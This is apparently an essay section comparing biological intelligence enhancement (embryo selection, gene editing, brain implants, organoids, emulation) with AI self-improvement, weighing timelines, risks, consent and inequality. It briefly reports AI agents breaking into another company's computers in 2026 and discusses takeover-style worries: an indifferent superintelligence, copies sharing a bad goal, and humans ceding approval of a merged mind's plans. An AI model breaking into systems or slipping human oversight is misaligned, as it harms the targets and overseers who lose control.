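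Advertised figures can look larger than these. Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this means the difference between the highest and lowest embryo, it agrees well with the table. But parents who didn't select would get an average embryo, not the lowest, so the expected gain from selection is half as much, about 7 points.

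Companies can also make a modest gain look large by presenting it as a reduced risk. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score below 70. Raising everyone by 7 points would cut that to 0.7%, a 70% reduction in the "risk of low IQ", although many of those who crossed the line would have moved from just below it to just above. This framing matters to parents. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,467 Americans, choosing between two embryos, avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

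All these gains are predictions. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. A direct test would have to follow many children born from selected embryos until they were old enough for reliable IQ tests.

### Repeated selection with laboratory-made eggs and sperm

One round of selection can't produce a mind beyond the human range, but many rounds might. Shulman and Bostrom proposed a procedure with four steps:

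1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. If each round gained 7.4 points, five rounds would gain 37 points in two and a half years, whereas five ordinary human generations take more than a century.

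Simple multiplication overestimates the gain, though, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on. Scores also become less accurate over the generations. Many of the variants they count are only markers that are usually inherited with the variants that have the effect, and each generation shuffles the DNA and breaks some of these links. A score based on living people also can't show what happens when an embryo has far more favourable variants than anyone in the data.

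Repeatedly crossing one couple's embryos would cause severe inbreeding. If the laboratory instead started with 32 unrelated donors, each would supply only about 3% of the final embryo's DNA after five rounds, and few couples might want a child so distantly related to them.

The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from eggs and sperm made from stem cells, but a fault that is acceptable in a mouse experiment could cause a child lifelong harm. A fault could also go unnoticed over several rounds without a birth, because there would be no child in whom it could appear.

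### Editing many genes

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, while selection can only choose from the combinations that chance supplies. Gwern lists several advantages of editing in *Embryo Editing*. A clinic can edit a single embryo instead of scoring a batch. If the best embryo out of ten fails to develop, parents who use selection must accept the second best, which cuts the average gain from 7.4 points to 4.8. Parents who use editing can give the next embryo the same edits.

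Editing would also have less sharply diminishing returns than embryo selection. Parents would need hundreds of embryos to double the gain from choosing among ten, while doubling the number of equally useful edits would roughly double the gain from editing.

However, gene editing requires knowing which variants cause the difference. Selection works fairly well with markers because an embryo inherits the marker and the causal variant together, but editing only the marker would do nothing. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them slightly. If each correct edit added a tenth of a point, matching the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos would take 74 edits. If each edit also had a 1% chance of causing damage, only 48% of embryos would be unharmed.

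### Brain–computer interfaces

An electronic link to the brain would work in people who are already alive. Vinge thought in 1993 that a link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But he thought it would be far harder to add a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones. He suggested putting the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, starting with animal embryos.

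Human trials have aimed to restore lost abilities. Electrodes record the activity of neurons while a paralysed person tries to move or speak, and a program learns to match the patterns to movements or sounds. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute this way, with about a quarter of them wrong. That is about 5 bits a second, on a measure that puts a fast typist at 10. In 2024, the company Neuralink reported that its first patient had controlled a computer cursor at 8 bits a second.

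These results can change a patient's life, but they only bring the patient closer to what a healthy person can do with a voice or a mouse. They don't show that an implant can make anyone think better. If conscious thought runs at only about 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister argue, a faster connection wouldn't raise that limit.

As summarised in *SRG 4*, Bostrom also doubts that brain-computer interfaces will produce superintelligence, because surgery is risky and the brain's existing inputs and outputs are hard to improve on. He considers it infeasible to copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, since each brain stores concepts in its own way.

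An implant might still help if it did some of the thinking itself, though the extra intelligence would then be the machine's, as Hutter noted. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) explores this case with a simple model, which assumes that a decision is someone's own only if the reasoning that makes their consent valid happens in their brain. Under that assumption, a more powerful implant can find better options without making the person any more able to consent to them. This conclusion rests on the assumption, not on experiments, but it identifies a drawback that a measure of total brainpower would miss.

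### Added brain tissue and neurons in a dish

Kitamura's proposed remedy is to extend the human brain with brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. If surgeons could connect one to a person's brain, the extra thinking would happen in living tissue. In the model, capacity can then grow without limit, but the risk to the person's identity grows too. Combining a smaller organoid with an implant reduces that risk.

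Nobody has shown that added tissue makes a person more intelligent. In 2022, Omer Revah and colleagues transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats to study brain development and disease. The tissue connected with the rats' neurons, and stimulating it could influence the animals' behaviour. To raise intelligence, the new tissue would also have to learn something useful and pass it to the rest of the brain without disrupting what the brain already did well.

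Other researchers use living neurons for computing, which doesn't raise anyone's intelligence. In the DishBrain experiment, neurons growing on a grid of electrodes got better at the video game Pong when they received feedback on their play. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) reports that such systems can respond to a signal in under 10 milliseconds. But neuron cultures vary and change over time, and they have no direct equivalent of the method that trains artificial networks. Barros and colleagues add that any comparison of energy use has to include the equipment that keeps the cells alive.

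In *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about computing with living cells. Two of them work at Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain. But they acknowledge that engineered networks of neurons don't fully reproduce the brain's layered organisation, and that brain-inspired chips are currently more robust and easier to scale up. An intelligent dish of neurons would be a new kind of machine, even though human cells did its computing.

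### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Researchers would scan a preserved brain, trace its neurons and connections, work out how each neuron responds to signals, and run the model.

In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't fully show how the neurons behave. Patel and colleagues describe work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the brain's outer layer.

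Brain emulation is a borderline case. It belongs to the biological route while researchers are copying the brain, but to the machine route once the copy is running, because the copy is a digital program that its owners could duplicate, pause, speed up or edit. The person who was scanned would be no more intelligent than before.

### Safety and side effects

Most of these methods would affect people who can't yet consent, and mistakes could last a lifetime. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer risk scores, does not support using polygenic screening on its own in routine care, partly because nobody has established its long-term effects on children.

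Genes that affect intelligence may also affect other traits. Critics worry that selecting for high IQ could raise the risk of autism or anorexia, because studies have found genetic links between these conditions and intelligence. Early evidence on the recent commercial score is reassuring. Among American children of European ancestry, those with higher scores had fewer attention problems and psychosis-like symptoms, and higher scores were not significantly linked to more autistic traits. But these comparisons were between children from different families, so better homes might explain part of the result.

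*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points to a strange result from one analysis of UK Biobank: variants that seemed to raise a child's cognitive ability directly tended to be associated with lower ability in the child when only the parents carried them. The essay suggests that this may come from errors researchers don't yet understand, rather than from genes that really work in opposite directions. Those errors could also affect the scores that companies sell.

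### Consent

An embryo cannot consent to selection or editing. Pearce replies that every ordinary conception is also a genetic experiment without the child's consent, though he admits that this argument "cuts both ways". The reply works better for selection than for editing, because a different selection would have produced a different person, while a faulty edit harms a child who could have been born without the fault.

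Parents may not choose freely either. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If many parents select for IQ to win places at a few universities, they all pay for the tests but the number of places stays the same. This objection is weaker when intelligence also benefits other people; for example, a better cancer researcher helps patients even if every rival researcher has improved just as much.

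### Inequality

*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Public funding could address the price, as it does for other medical care, but not all of the inequality, because most of the data behind these scores come from people of European ancestry and the scores work less well for everyone else. The recent commercial score keeps about 66% of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American figure comes from only 136 children.

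Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he was disappointed. An early reader warned him that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. Embryo selection, with a gain of about 7 points, does not create such an elite. The worry applies to repeated selection or extensive editing, which could put a small group far outside the normal range within one generation.

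### What higher test scores would mean

People can get much better at IQ tests without becoming more intelligent to the same degree. Scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, the average person at the start of a century would score 70 by the standards at its end, close to a common threshold for intellectual disability. It is implausible that half the population was that impaired.

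A genetic gain might be different, since it wouldn't come from growing familiarity with tests. Siblings with higher polygenic scores tend to get more education and earn more than their brothers and sisters, so the score captures something that matters beyond tests. But the effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the recent commercial score is associated with only 0.15 standard deviations more education, and the same research found no significant link with happiness.

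Larger gains in intelligence are harder to measure. A gain of 7 points leaves most people within the range that IQ tests can measure, but a gain of 100 points would give them scores that, like the IQ of 250 Yampolskiy discusses, have no clear meaning. Developers would have to judge such minds by their abilities, as they already do with AI.

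## How the biological route differs from the machine route

Both routes could form a loop in which smarter minds produce still smarter ones, but the machine loop could run much faster. An AI that improved itself every three months would complete 100 cycles in the 25 years a child needs to grow up and train as a researcher. If each cycle made the AI only 1% more able, its ability would multiply by 2.7 over that time. To keep pace, each human generation would have to be 2.7 times as able as the one before.

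### How many rounds fit into 25 years

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would let embryos have offspring without growing up first. In *In Vitro Eugenics*, the philosopher Sparrow (2013) estimated that each generation would take four to six months, allowing 20 to 30 generations in ten years. Making sperm from stem cells might take 35 to 70 days. The new embryo needs another seven days to develop, and growing enough stem cells from it takes at least 28 more. Eggs could be the slowest part, since they take about six months to mature in the body.

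Nobody can yet grow mature human eggs or sperm from stem cells, although it has worked in mice. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) announced that the company had turned human blood cells into stem cells and then into early eggs, which it still has to grow to maturity. Similarly, EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes human cells that began but did not complete the cell division that produces sperm.

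The table compares the loops, assuming that all of them work. The two rows for adults use illustrative times.

| Loop | One round | Rounds in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Training new AI models | 3 months | 100 |
| Breeding embryos in a laboratory | 4 to 6 months | 50 to 75 |
| Adults changing their own brains and checking the result after a year | 1 year | 25 |
| Adults waiting for a five-year trial of each change | 5 years | 5 |
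| Children growing up | 25 years | 1 |

The figure for embryos makes breeding look more competitive with AI than it is, because embryos can't do research until they grow up. If scientists bred embryos for ten years and then let a child grow up, they would wait about 35 years for the first smarter colleague, which is enough time for 140 AI cycles. Laboratory breeding could make the gain from each cycle of self-improvement much larger, but each cycle would still take a generation. Enhancing adults is the only biological method that shortens the cycle.

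A better AI may also help developers train the next one sooner, but a brilliant geneticist produced by the biological route can't shorten the next generation's pregnancies or childhoods.

### Copying, editing and undoing

The gains per round are hard to compare because IQ points don't apply to AI, but the two routes also differ in how much of each gain goes toward producing the next one. An AI company can put every copy of a new model to work on AI research, while parents can't make their children become geneticists. If 10,000 children each gained 7 IQ points from embryo selection and one in a thousand of them became a geneticist, the field would gain ten slightly better researchers.

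Software is also "copyable without limit", as Pearce puts it, and can run on many kinds of hardware. A clone of an outstanding scientist, by contrast, would be a baby with the same genes but none of the knowledge. Once developers have trained a model to do something, every copy can do it, whereas every human student has to learn calculus from scratch. Yampolskiy adds that AI systems might share their internal representations of complex concepts directly, without putting them into words.

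Another advantage, in his view, is that programmers can edit source code quickly, unlike DNA. He notes that people already have access to their own "source code" but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. This contrast is weaker for neural networks, since developers don't understand how a model's weights produce its intelligence either. Their main advantage is that they can change a model's training, run the old and new versions on the same thousand problems and compare the results within days. Pearce points out that nearly every human is genetically unique, which makes it very difficult to compare an edited person fairly with an unedited one.

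If a new model turns out worse, its developers can return to the saved copy of the old one. Laboratory breeding would allow something similar until a child is born, because researchers could freeze embryos from each generation and go back to them. Sparrow warns that they might need to, because small errors in the chemical marks that control gene activity could be harmless in one round but build up over many. However, cells reset most of these marks in each generation.

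The machine route isn't always reversible either, since a company can't recall a model that someone has stolen or that thousands of people have downloaded. A harmful genetic edit spreads much more slowly, because it affects one child at first and people have decades to notice the harm before that child has children.

### Bigger brains and bigger computers

Nobody knows how intelligent a biological or artificial mind could become, but the summary of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence 5* expresses confidence that artificial minds have far more room to improve. Pearce thinks people could escape one biological limit, the width of the birth canal, by reshaping the skull to hold a larger brain.

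A larger brain would have longer connections, though. The fastest nerves carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. Takahashi notes that the speed of light limits how quickly a spread-out AI can respond as a single mind, but by this measure signals could cross a computer the size of a small country as quickly as they cross a human brain.

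### Who is left behind

The machine route would open an intelligence gap between AI and all of humanity. Even the AI's owners would be unable to follow its most advanced work unaided. On the biological route, the gap would be among humans, so some people would have the greater intelligence themselves.

Who can be enhanced depends on the method. Embryo selection can't help anyone already alive, so enhanced children would surpass their parents. Adult enhancement would be open to existing people who could afford it and accepted the risk. The gap between enhanced and unenhanced people would also open slowly. If clinics enhanced 1% of babies from now on, after 25 years fewer than 1% of people would be enhanced, and the oldest of them would just be starting their careers. Governments would have time to widen access or stop the practice.

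Eden sees a race between two singularities, one of artificial minds and one of enhanced humans, and thinks that which comes first could determine whether humanity gets the best or the worst outcome in its history.

But Eden also gives a reason to doubt that a singularity of enhanced humans would be safe. Any superintelligence, even one descended from ordinary people, might be "lethally indifferent" to them, and the danger grows with the intelligence gap. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they hate pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to.

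The comparison with animals fits AI better than it fits the first enhanced humans. People and pigs differ in much more than intelligence, and they share no language or family ties. Enhanced children would grow up in ordinary families, and many people care deeply for relatives who are far less able. These ties might weaken after many generations of enhancement, especially if enhanced people lived and married mostly among themselves.

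### Would enhanced humans keep human values?

Those who consider the biological route safe usually argue that enhanced people would start with human values, while developers have to instil values in an AI and may fail. Pearce advocates enhancement but shares Vinge's worry that evolution made people dangerous to their rivals. He notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He thinks that, in an age of weapons of mass destruction, leaving human nature unchanged is more dangerous than a runaway AI. He would therefore change people's emotions as well as their intelligence.

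This creates a dilemma for the safety argument. Enhanced people who keep human nature also keep its violence, but if they edit that nature, we can no longer infer much about how they will behave from their resemblance to ordinary people.

The biological route still has two advantages. Modest enhancement would produce people whose values fall within the familiar human range, from saints to murderers, which societies already have laws and institutions to handle. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so some could oppose others' plans, whereas a million copies of an AI with a bad goal would all share that goal. Both advantages shrink as the enhancements get larger, and the second could disappear if everyone chose the same edits.

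### Too slow to keep up, but perhaps able to help

Bostrom doesn't think enhanced humans could keep up with machines. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he argues that the limits on machine intelligence are far above those of any biological brain, even an enhanced one. He expects enhancement to make superintelligent machines arrive sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He would still prefer to enhance people first, so that a more competent generation could oversee the transition.

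That plan works only if enhancement helps safety research more than AI research, or if wiser people choose to wait. Suppose superintelligence is 30 years away at the normal pace and a reliable way to control it is 33 years away. If enhanced researchers work 20% faster on both, superintelligence arrives after 25 years and the control method after 27.5, which is still too late.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* describes repeated embryo selection as strategically important for developing friendly AI. But a child conceived at the end of 2026 would turn 25 in 2052, and several forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in the late 2020s. Unless those forecasts are badly wrong, enhanced children could help only if governments delayed AI by decades. A 60-day waiting period would gain only a few months.

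### Could an organic singularity come first?

The biologists Sharov and Gordon (2013) suggested in *Life Before Earth* that an "organic singularity" might arrive before the technological one. They thought genetic changes, hormones and growth factors during brain development might give people more neurons with better connections. They also expected brain–computer interfaces to add memory and fields of vision, and to work best if surgeons installed them early in life.

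Sharov and Gordon's prediction depended partly on doubts about machines. They argued that forecasters were extrapolating from computer speed alone, which doubled roughly every year, while broader measures of civilisation grow more slowly. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25. They therefore expected steady exponential growth with a doubling time of about 20 years and saw no sign of a technological singularity. They also thought machines would be harmless until they could fully reproduce themselves, since humans control the resources.

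So far, the order looks like the reverse of what they suggested. AI does much of AI research, while nobody has raised a healthy person's intelligence with the methods they listed. Their point about broad measures is still useful, because rapid progress in software doesn't make everything else grow as fast. Their argument about reproduction was weaker, since the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers in 2026 didn't need to build factories first.

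### Which part of a merged mind does the thinking?

Kurzweil argues that humans and machines will merge, so neither has to lose the race. Pearce also expects "symbiosis" rather than replacement, with AI built into genetically enhanced bodies and brains.

A simple example illustrates Hutter's point that nearly all the growth would be in the machine. Suppose that a brain and its implant each do half of a person's thinking, and the implant's capacity doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After ten years the brain does about 0.1% of the thinking, and after twenty about one part in a million. Removing the brain then would hardly reduce the system's ability, while removing the implant would leave an ordinary person.

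The brain might still direct the implant, as an owner can direct a company without doing its work. But in Kitamura's model, a more powerful implant doesn't make a person more able to consent, which suggests that the brain's control wouldn't grow with the implant's power. The two can't exchange information faster than the brain can process it. If Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is right, a person could answer at most ten yes-or-no questions a second from an implant that compared billions of options. The comprehension gap would then be between a person's own brain and their implant.

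Keeping the brain in charge would put a merged mind at a competitive disadvantage. If an implant worked out each plan in one second and waited ten seconds for the brain's approval, the merged mind would take 11 times as long as an equally fast rival AI that didn't need approval. People who wanted to keep up would be tempted to approve more and more plans automatically.

Kurzweil's best reply is that the machine part would be the person too. If it had developed alongside the brain, with the same memories and habits, losing the brain might matter no more than losing any other organ. Pearce would disagree, because he believes digital computers aren't conscious, so a mind that moved into one would gradually stop experiencing anything. That question is unsettled. But even if Kurzweil is right about identity, a mind that runs almost entirely on chips has a machine's generation time and ceiling,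 and can be copied like a machine.

### Could AI speed up biology enough?

AI is already speeding up some biology. In October 2026, Zimmer reported in The New York Times that scientists had treated a patient with AI-designed viruses for the first time.

Suppose a genetic enhancement takes ten years to design, ten years to test and 25 years to produce an adult researcher, or 45 years in all. If AI made the design work a hundred times faster, the total would fall to about 35 years. Even instant design would save only another month or so. For an enhancement that worked in adults, the same speedup would cut the total from 20 years to about ten, nearly all of it testing.

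Simulation can avoid some of the wait. But Takahashi notes that when the answer depends on the detailed properties of the material, a computer has to model the material so finely that the simulation usually runs more slowly than the real process. A human brain developing over 20 years may well be such a case.

AI could still shorten trials by finding early signs of success or harm, though it might miss a side effect that normally appears after 30 years. It might also discover a treatment so different from today's methods that these estimates don't apply. Even then, AI systems would be improving several times a year, so faster human enhancement would close the gap only if AI stopped improving or people held it back.

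People could save the most time by skipping trials and trusting the AI's prediction that an enhancement was safe. But they would be letting an AI they couldn't understand redesign their brains, when the purpose of the enhancement was to help them understand that AI.
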